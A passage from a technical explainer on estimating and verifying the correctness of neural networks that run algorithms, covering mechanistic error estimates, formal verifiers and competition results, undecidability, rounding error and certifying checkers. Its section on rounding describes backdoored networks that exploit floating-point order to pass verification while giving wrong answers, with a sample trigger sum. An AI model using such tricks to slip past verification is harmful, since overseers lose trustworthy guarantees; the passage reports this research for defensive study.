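Since p − q is always x₀, p′ is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀, and q′ is the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁, with negative values set to zero. The score for position 0 is p′ − q′ = x₁ − x₀, and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁. For the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly outputs position 0.

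The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights have different sizes. Its score for position 1 minus its score for position 0 equals

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which neurons are active, and this divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges around the origin. In four of them, the larger coefficient is on the side that keeps the answer right. If x₁ is well above a positive x₀, for example, a₁ is larger than a₀, so the difference is certainly negative and the network names position 0.

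The other two wedges lie around the line x₀ = x₁, where the numbers are close. There the network is right only as far as a₀ and a₁ are equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2^11. The line on which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted slightly away from x₀ = x₁, by an angle of about 2^−12 radians in each wedge. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is

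2 × 2^−12 / 2π = 1/(2π × 2^11) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. The deduction also shows which inputs cause errors. If a₀ is larger than a₁ by one part in 2^11 when both inputs are positive, the network misjudges pairs such as 1 and 1.0003.

The surprise adds up as follows.

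| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculation accounts for the error rate almost exactly. ARC finds it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimisation to make the coefficients nearly equal, and therefore considers the network fully understood.

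### The network that resisted explanation

Going through the wedges one by one works only for very small networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands this network too.

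The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC explained some of its neurons. One holds approximately the largest number up to the step before last, or 0 if all were negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, and for two of them that maximum leaves out one earlier number. Such maximums are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only when that number is the largest on the list. ARC wrote a 99% accurate network by hand using 22 neurons built on this principle.

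The trained network has only 16 neurons, and ARC explained five of them. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected. The descriptions of the five are approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine. ARC therefore had a partial explanation but no estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling. It published the problem as an open challenge and said that solving it for most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough.

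Several readers attempted the challenge. Keane set every input except the two largest to zero and found that the network became 100% accurate, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its errors. Removing almost any neuron sharply reduced the accuracy. Keane then recorded which neurons were active at each step. Once this pattern is fixed, every step is linear, so a researcher can multiply the steps together and study them as a single matrix.

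These findings describe much of the network's behaviour, but Keane observed the patterns in actual runs, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce from the weights how often each pattern occurs and how often it leads to an error. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk about these networks, Hilton still described them as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

### Beating sampling on random networks

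ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of feed-forward networks with random weights for normally distributed inputs.

A single neuron that computes max(0, 0.6x + 0.8y) is a simple example. If x and y are independent standard normal inputs, then 0.6x + 0.8y is also standard normal, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron's average output is therefore exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. It would typically take about 21,000 random samples to estimate this value to within 1%.

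In later layers the values are only approximately normal, so the method tracks their averages, their correlations and, for greater precision, measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. It passes these quantities from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

For layers of n neurons and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed, the required error is small enough and the neurons apply polynomial functions. In experiments with max(0, z) neurons, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N sampled runs, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events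 100 times rarer than 1 in N.

Training undermines the assumption behind these estimates. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from a normal distribution important, and the method cannot determine which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that it would update at every training step. Estimates for a network that has learned an algorithm would probably require a lot of this advice, because the network's weights are far from random.

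## Automated verifiers, undecidable questions and rounding error

Unlike the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a general-purpose verifier does not need a new mathematical argument for each network design. The user supplies the weights, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output, and the program searches for a counterexample. In the usual terminology, the query is SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none exists, in which case the network is correct on every allowed input (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*).

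### How a verifier settles a query

Most verifiers work best on networks whose neurons compute max(0, z). Engineers call such a neuron a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Take a network with two ReLUs that should output the larger of two numbers a and b, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output is wrong if y < a, if y < b, or if y is greater than both. A verifier has to find values of a and b that satisfy the network's equations and one of these conditions, or prove that none exist.

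It usually starts with bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of the inputs. Since b is never negative, h₂ always equals b. The first ReLU remains undecided, because a − b can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Adding the separate ranges of h₁ and h₂ gives y ≤ 2. A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

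y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This bound is still too loose to prove even that y never exceeds 1, so the verifier splits the problem on the undecided ReLU.

1. If a ≥ b, then h₁ = a − b and y = a. This is not below a or b, and it is not greater than a.
2. If a ≤ b, then h₁ = 0 and y = b. This is not below a or b, and it is not greater than b.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the query is UNSAT. A query with k undecided ReLUs can have 2^k cases, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as its bounds rule out a wrong output.

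The result depends on the precondition. If a and b may be as low as −1, the second ReLU is undecided too, and the verifier finds counterexamples such as a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for which the network outputs 1. The result also depends on the tolerance. A trained network might compute 1.01·h₁ + h₂ and output 1.01 for a = 1 and b = 0. This network fails the exact specification, but a verifier can prove that its error never exceeds 0.01.

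*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) presented an influential early verifier. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the verifier temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, such as an input of 0.4 with an output of 0. It then repairs the inconsistencies and splits a ReLU only if necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One of the properties is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

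Inputs to algorithms are often discrete, such as whether an edge exists in a graph, but verifiers work with real numbers and commonly let such an input range from 0 to 1. An UNSAT result still covers every valid graph, but a SAT result may only mean that the network fails when an edge has a value such as 0.5. Requiring every input to be exactly 0 or 1 removes these false alarms, but it adds a split for each possible edge, and a 20-node graph has 190 possible edges.

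### What current tools can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs the leading verifiers on hardware of equal cost. It ranked seven tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 13 in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with case splitting, won in both years. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

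| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that each query covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a flight controller | 275 | A ring-shaped region of states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | A whole square (two inputs) | 32 of 32 |
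| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one picture | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | Changes to the pixels of one picture | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A tiny change to a picture leaves most ReLUs on the same side of zero, so a verifier may have to split on few of them, even in a network with 138 million parameters. A network that executes an algorithm has to be correct on its whole range of inputs, so the control systems, with two to six inputs each, are a better comparison. The ten-parameter Bellman-Ford circuit that He, Jenne and colleagues extracted is smaller than any network in the table.

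Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies values together and takes exponentials, so a transformer remains nonlinear even after every ReLU has been split. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. Work on graph networks has also begun, and the 2026 version of NNV, which came fifth, accepts them.

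A high score doesn't guarantee that a tool's proofs are sound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers counted all 200 proofs as correct because no other tool found a counterexample. But the queries came from pictures on which an attack had already failed to find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, although it only samples and optimises, and its developer acknowledges that its UNSAT results are unsound.

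### One step, a region and induction

Running a processor 100 times is equivalent to running a network 100 times as deep, and a query about 100 rounds proves nothing about round 101. Induction avoids both problems. The verifier works with a region R of possible states and has to establish three facts:

1. Every run starts in R.
2. From any state in R, one application of the processor performs the algorithm's next step correctly.
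3. The resulting state is also in R.

Every later step is then correct too. The method resembles exhaustive checking of discrete states, except that R can contain infinitely many states.

This check would have exposed the flaw in the earlier breadth-first search network, whose numbers shrink by a factor of 0.9 with every hop until they fall below the threshold of 0.5. Let R be all states with numbers between 0 and 1. The query is whether a node at 0 can end up at 0.5 or less when its largest neighbour is above 0.5. A verifier might return a counterexample with the neighbour at 0.55, which puts the node at 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, without running the network on a deep graph.

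Real runs never produce 0.55, since the numbers are powers of 0.9. A counterexample of this kind may mean only that R is too large. Shrinking R would not help here, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 occurs in real runs and also fails.

A better network could take q, the largest number among a node and its neighbours, and compute

new value = max(0, 1.5q − 0.25) − max(0, 1.5q − 1.25).

Let R contain the states in which every unreached node is between 0 and 0.1 and every reached node is between 0.9 and 1. If no node in the neighbourhood has been reached, q is at most 0.1, both terms are zero and the new value is 0. If at least one has, q is at least 0.9 and the new value is 1. The starting state, with values of 0 and 1, is in R and every round keeps the state in R, so the network is correct on every graph for any number of rounds. Because q is a single number, the verifier needs only two small queries with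 one input each.

The weights don't have to be exact. With 1.45 in place of 1.5, both queries still succeed. Even if a badly trained output weight turned every 1 into 0.95, the next round would start inside R, so the error could not build up.

This approach fails, or becomes much harder, in several common situations. Distances in Bellman-Ford grow with path length and eventually exceed any fixed bound, so the proof has to limit the total length. They also can't snap to one of two values, and small errors accumulate unless the network rounds its estimates. If nodes take a sum or a mean of their messages, the result depends on the number of neighbours, and no query of fixed size covers every possible number.

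Hidden vectors are a greater obstacle for typical trained processors. The proof needs a region of hidden states large enough to contain all its successors but small enough to exclude any state from which the next step is wrong. With a hundred or more continuous numbers per node, finding such a region may be harder than the proof itself.

The control benchmarks use the same kind of argument. The safety certificates require a system that starts in a safe region to stay there, and each network already includes the system's dynamics. Three tools settled all 12 safety queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The stability benchmark concerns a quantity that should fall as the system runs. If such a quantity falls by at least a fixed amount in every round and can't go below zero, the run has to end, so a verifier could use it to prove that a network with a learned stopping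 rule will stop. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 stability queries, while PyRAT settled eight.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

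One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the reason. It turns logical formulas into networks, so that finding a counterexample means finding values that make the formula true. Consider the clause "x or y or not z", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The neuron

max(0, z − x − y)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. A network can subtract the outputs of all such neurons from 1, and the result is 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, it can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Deciding whether the formula has a solution, a standard NP-complete problem, is now a query about a network with a single hidden layer. Depth is therefore not the source of the difficulty.

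The formulas had up to 100 variables, which allows up to 2^100 combinations of values. Four tools still settled all 100 queries. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks that people want to verify may be much easier.

### Questions that no algorithm can decide

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that when input graphs can be any size, no algorithm can answer every verification query about graph networks that give one output for a whole graph. The networks in the proof use ReLUs, sum the messages at each node, and sum all the node vectors at the end. The theorem also requires that the precondition allow enough neighbours per node and sufficiently expressive labels, and that the postcondition be able to test whether an output equals a given integer or whether one class scores higher than all others.

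The proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. Each domino in a set has one string on top and another below. The aim is to lay dominoes in a row, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom read the same. With the dominoes a/ab and ba/a, placing the first before the second gives "aba" on both sides. Sälzer and Lange translate each set into a graph network that outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could settle every query could therefore decide whether a solution exists for every set, which no algorithm can do.

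They also prove that verification is possible for networks that give an output for a single node, provided that the number of neighbours per node is limited and the conditions on labels and outputs are linear. Because of this limit, the part of the graph that affects a node's output can have only finitely many shapes, and a verifier can treat each one as an ordinary ReLU network. This may still be impractical, since with at most three neighbours per node and ten layers, that part of the graph can contain 3,070 nodes. The number of layers also has to be fixed, so the result does not cover a processor that runs for as many rounds as the graph requires. It is unknown whether verification is possible for a range of cases between the two theorems.

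Similar limits apply to networks that process sequences. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) notes that almost all verification questions are undecidable for transformers with both an encoder and a decoder, because these models are so expressive. Yang and colleagues' construction from Hilbert's tenth problem shows that, for some two-layer transformers, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given network accepts at least one string. Equivalence between recurrent networks and certain probabilistic automata is also undecidable, which limits extraction methods based on L*.

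Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every network. Many individual networks still have short proofs, including the breadth-first search network with the clipped update. Similarly, Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but he could still write his 1949 proof about the factorial program. A sound verifier may also return "unknown", and a designer can then change the network until a proof succeeds.

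All these theorems depend on something being unlimited, such as the size of the graph, the length of the string or the precision of the numbers. A real recurrent network with a hidden state of 100 32-bit numbers has at most 2^3,200 possible states, so its equivalence with a finite automaton is decidable in principle, although there are far too many states to go through in practice. Limited precision also changes what the network computes, and most proofs don't account for this.

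### When a verified network breaks its proof

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. As a result, the order of additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰. The same problem can affect path lengths. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

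Rounding can make even the two-neuron network for max(a, b) return a value less than a, which its proof rules out. Let a = 0.5 + 2^−24 and b = 2^−25. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^−24 apart, so a − b falls exactly halfway between 0.5 and a. Under the standard rounding rule, it becomes 0.5. Adding b gives another tie, which also rounds to 0.5, so the network returns 0.5 instead of a.

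A rounding error of 0.00000006 would rarely matter, but attackers can exploit much larger effects of rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct images that violated verified guarantees. They could also fool another verifier, CROWN, if they could change the network's weights or architecture. Cordeiro and colleagues cite other researchers who built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

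A simple backdoor could use the sum 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 − 16,777,216. The result is 2 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when the terms are added from left to right. A network can use this difference to trigger a wrong answer that a proof misses because it assumes exact arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that even a verifier that rounds carefully can correctly bound a network's exact output but fail to bound the deployed system's output, which also depends on the order and precision of its operations. They built networks that detect this order and precision and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

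The order of operations is often unknown. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks in verification, does not specify it. Software may also merge layers to save time or choose how to compute a layer based on the workload. The organisers of the 2026 competition had to pick a reference, so they ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the ONNX software. If the output met the condition for a wrong answer only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had reported UNSAT.

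A network that executes an algorithm can be protected well against rounding error in two ways. The first is to leave a margin between the network's outputs and the thresholds in the proof. The clipped breadth-first search network produces exactly 0 or 1, while the proof needs only 0.1 or less and 0.9 or more, so ordinary rounding errors of about 0.0000001 can't affect the result. The verifier also has to bound the intermediate values, to exclude networks that use huge numbers to make rounding errors large. The second is to use integers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition as long as they don't overflow. Verifying integer networks requires methods such as integer programming, which differ from those of the leading tools.

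### Different answers at temperature zero

Rounding also explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so its output should never vary. A common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, so they add numbers in a different order each time.

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab showed that the variation comes mainly from changes in server load. A server processes requests from different users in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. The software may then divide up its sums differently, which changes the last digits of the model's scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer continues from there. This happens on ordinary processors as well as on graphics chips. Willison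 (2025) quotes the company's finding that computing the scores usually involves no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first, so this is not the main cause.

Thinking Machines Lab released operations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, uses these operations to make its output fully reproducible.

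Exhaustive testing depends on reproducible output, though reproducible output isn't necessarily correct. A verifier who has run a language model on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers has checked it only for the batch sizes used in the test. With another batch size, the model could give a different answer to a sum on which two answers were nearly tied. If the order of additions inside the model is fixed, and the hardware and software stay the same, the test also covers the deployed model.

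### Certificates and checkers

Verifiers are large programs and have faults. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. A user can easily check a SAT result by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT result has no counterexample, so the user has to trust the verifier unless it also produces a proof.

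Marabou, a verifier by several of the same researchers as Reluplex, can produce a proof. The proof is a tree in which each branch is a case of a ReLU and each leaf shows that one case is impossible. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains that the leaves rely on the Farkas lemma. Under this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction.

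In the max(a, b) example, one leaf covers the case a ≥ b with the wrong output y < b. The constraints are

y − a = 0, a − b ≥ 0 and b − y > 0.

Adding the three constraints cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 > 0. The certificate for this leaf consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. A checker only has to add up the constraints, which requires far simpler code than finding the proof.

The first checker for Marabou was a C++ program that itself used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a language in which they could both run the checker and prove it correct. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

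Proof size is the other problem, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten proofs by first simplifying the network. They merge neurons with similar ranges and replace them with an interval wide enough to contain the resulting error. One proof then shows that every output of the original network lies within the simplified network's range of outputs, and a second shows that this range contains no wrong answer. They had not yet evaluated the method.

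A certificate covers only the network described by its constraints, usually in exact arithmetic, so the running system may still behave differently. But it removes the need to trust the verifier, which matters more as verifiers become harder to inspect. Wehbe and Bak created Vibecheck, the competition's 2026 runner-up, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT results as a long-term goal of the competition.

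## Checking each answer instead of the network

If a short program can check each answer, a user can accept the answers that pass without verifying the network. Marabou's certificates work in a similar way, but they concern a property of the whole network rather than one output.

### Answers with a witness

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm certifying if it returns an answer y and a witness w for each input x. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. The checker has to be simple, and so does the proof that it never accepts a wrong answer.

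One of their examples is deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins two different colours. If they can, the witness is such a colouring. If they can't, the witness is a cycle with an odd number of edges, because alternating the colours around it would give the first and last nodes the same colour even though an edge joins them. The designer needs to know that every graph without such a colouring contains an odd cycle, to be sure that the algorithm can always find a witness, but the user doesn't need that theorem.

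Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after a failure in LEDA, their library of graph algorithms. One of its programs tested whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had rejected, along with such a drawing of it. The algorithm was correct, but the program had a bug. They later changed the program to output a justification for every answer. The program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. Another program, which finds the largest set of edges without shared endpoints, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Checkers this short are easier to verify, and *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* describes formal correctness proofs for some of them.

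A trained network can take the place of the algorithm, because the checker assumes nothing about where the answer and the witness came from.

### Checking shortest distances

For shortest paths, the distances themselves can serve as the witness. Take a graph with positive edge lengths in which every node is reachable from the source s, and let D(v) be the proposed distance of node v. The distances are all correct if they meet three conditions:

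1. D(s) = 0.
2. D(v) ≤ D(u) + w(u,v) for every edge in both directions, so no edge would shorten any distance.
3. Every node v except s has a neighbour u with D(v) = D(u) + w(u,v), which accounts for its distance exactly.

McConnell and colleagues first prove that no distance is too large. D starts at 0 at the source and, by condition 2, rises by at most the length of each edge along a shortest path to any node. They then prove by contradiction that no distance is too small. Suppose some are, and let v be the node with the smallest D among them. By condition 3, v has a neighbour u with D(v) = D(u) + w(u,v). Since w(u,v) is positive, D(u) is smaller than D(v), so D(u) is not too small and must be exact. There is then a real path to v of length D(u) + w(u,v) = D(v), so D(v) is not too small, which is a contradiction.

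In the four-node example from the beginning, the correct distances for s, a, b and c are 0, 3, 1 and 4. Suppose a network gets the first three right. The checker compares the network's value for c with the two candidate distances through c's neighbours.

| Proposed D(c) | Through a: 3 + 1 | Through b: 1 + 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Accepted |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | Rejected, because edge a–c would shorten the distance |
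| 3 | 4 | 6 | Rejected, because no neighbour accounts for it |

A network that stopped Bellman-Ford one round too early would return the value 5. Condition 3 is also necessary, because if every distance were 0, no edge could shorten any of them, and further rounds of Bellman-Ford would change nothing.

The check needs one addition and one comparison for each direction of each edge. This is about as much work as one round of Bellman-Ford, which may need n − 1 rounds.

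Edges of length 0 break the proof. Suppose s–u has length 1 and u–v has length 0. If the network gives both u and v a distance of 0, each distance equals the other plus the length of the edge between them, so the checker accepts both, although the correct distance is 1. McConnell and colleagues solve this by also giving each node a whole number that must increase along any edge of length 0 used to justify a distance.

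Networks that compute with real numbers will rarely meet condition 3 exactly. If conditions 2 and 3 hold to within a tolerance t, and every edge is longer than t, then by the same argument no distance is off by more than (n − 1)·t. For 1,000 nodes and a tolerance of 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.1. If all edge lengths are whole numbers, the user can round the outputs and then run the exact check.

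Some networks return the previous node on each route instead of a distance, as Mohsenvand's did on the map of 250 towns. The checker can then add up the lengths along each route, reject any route that goes in a circle, and test condition 2. These checks would have exposed the copies that failed on distant towns.

### Checking and correcting without a witness

Many programs return an answer without a witness. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) let the checker run the same program P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If P's answer on the current input is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability. If that answer is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject.

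One of their checkers tests answers about graph isomorphism, which is whether two graphs G and H are the same except for the names of their nodes. Suppose P outputs that they differ. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its node names, and runs P to compare the result with G. If G and H differ, a correct P will output "same" when the checker picked G and "different" when it picked H. If G and H are the same, the shuffled graph contains no information about the pick, so P's output matches the pick only half the time. A wrong answer has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such rounds.

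A self-corrector goes further and recovers the right answer from a program that is only mostly correct. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, introduced this method for functions with a suitable algebraic structure. For modular addition, the identity is

a + b = (r + s) + ((a − r) + (b − s)) mod p,

where r and s are random. The network computes r + s and (a − r) + (b − s), and ordinary code does the rest. Suppose a network for p = 59 gets 20 + 50 wrong. With r = 33 and s = 8, it receives the pair 33 and 8, whose sum is 41, and the pair 46 and 42, whose sum is 29. Adding 41 and 29 gives 70, or 11 mod 59, which is the right answer.

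Each of the two pairs, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 3,481 possible pairs, whatever a and b are. If the network is wrong on a fraction ε of all pairs, the probability that at least one of its two answers is wrong is at most 2ε. If ε is below 1/4, each attempt is right more than half the time, and the most common result of many attempts is very probably correct.

The network that Zhong and colleagues reduced to three circles was right on 91.4% of inputs. One attempt would therefore succeed at least 82.8% of the time, and the majority answer from 41 attempts would be wrong less than once in a million times. With a single circle, the network was right too rarely for this method to work.

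Self-correction needs evidence that the network is mostly right. Blum and colleagues obtain it without knowing any correct answers, by testing whether the network's outputs satisfy an equation that the correct function satisfies. If f(a,b) is the output for inputs a and b, then f(a,b) + f(c,d) should equal f(a + c, b + d). MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* proves that if this equation fails for a fraction δ of random choices, with δ below 1/16, then some function that always satisfies it matches the network on all but a fraction 2δ of inputs. That function might still be the wrong one, since a network that always returned 0 would pass. A further test therefore checks that the output rises by 1 whenever either input does.

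For addition, all this is only an illustration, because the code around the network already has to add and subtract modulo p. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains that a tester or corrector should do something quantifiably different from computing the function directly. McConnell and colleagues give an identity in which the program also does the final addition:

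add(x, y) = add(add(x, r), add(y, −r)).

This leaves less of the computation to ordinary code, but the first input in the query add(x, r) is always x. A network that is wrong whenever its first input is 7 would be right on 58 of every 59 pairs, and the identity could not correct its answers to 7 + y.

The method is more useful for harder functions. For modular multiplication, the corrector splits each factor into two random parts and adds the four products. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. By Warmbrand's formula, 166 attempts reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to one in a million. After a Pentium chip made errors in division, *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building checkers and correctors of this kind into hardware and software.

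### Models trained to prove their answers

A network can also learn to produce a witness. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train self-proving models, which give an answer and then try to convince a fixed verifier that it is right. People write the verifier and prove that it is sound. Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that for every input, and whatever the model does, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability. The model is scored on its verifiability, which is an average, the share of random inputs on which the verifier accepts the model's answer.

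They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The witness is a pair of whole numbers z₀ and z₁, and the verifier accepts the answer y if

y = z₀·x₀ + z₁·x₁

and y divides both x₀ and x₁. For 212 and 159, the answer 53 has the witness 1 and −1, because 212 − 159 = 53, and 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of x₀ and x₁ also divides z₀·x₀ + z₁·x₁, so no common divisor can be larger than y. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

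Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in three ways. In transcript learning, the model learned to imitate answers and witnesses that the verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generated its own answers and witnesses, and training reinforced those that passed. Annotated transcript learning added the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the witness, to the transcripts, much as hints show graph networks an algorithm's intermediate steps.

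| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to find a witness was harder than learning to find the answer. Training with verifier feedback needs no example witnesses, but that run took more than a month, while each annotated run took about 75 minutes. The annotated models also proved more answers than they could have using only the steps shown in training. They had evidently learned something beyond those steps, but the verifier's guarantee does not depend on what it was.

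Harder tasks may need an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks the model several rounds of questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes doubly efficient proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier nearly linear time. Even a prover with unlimited computing power is very unlikely to convince the verifier of a false answer. According to Amit and colleagues, such proofs exist for all problems that circuits of polynomial size and small depth can solve, roughly those that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. For these problems, a user could check a long computation without repeating it.

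These guarantees require a verifier with a proof of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts self-proving models with prover-verifier games, which researchers have mainly used to train models to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses ordinary language models as verifiers and acknowledges that the formal guarantees do not apply to them. It can only measure how well the verifiers' verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

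*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) points out that a model can be wrong on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others. It therefore uses a fixed model to produce the answer and trains a second model to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing that answer.

### Rejected answers, missing witnesses and traces

An accepted answer is correct even if the network has a backdoor, used an unknown procedure, or had its scores changed by rounding errors. If the check is randomised, a small chance of error remains. Accepting one answer doesn't show that the network will get the next input right. A rejected answer may still be correct, because the error may be in the witness. After plain transcript learning, for example, nearly 39% of the model's answers were correct but unproved.

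A user can run an ordinary algorithm whenever an answer fails the check. The whole system is then correct on every input, even if nothing has been proved about the network. This approach saves time only if most answers pass and running the network and the check takes much less time than running the algorithm. It can save little time on shortest distances, because Dijkstra's algorithm is already fast.

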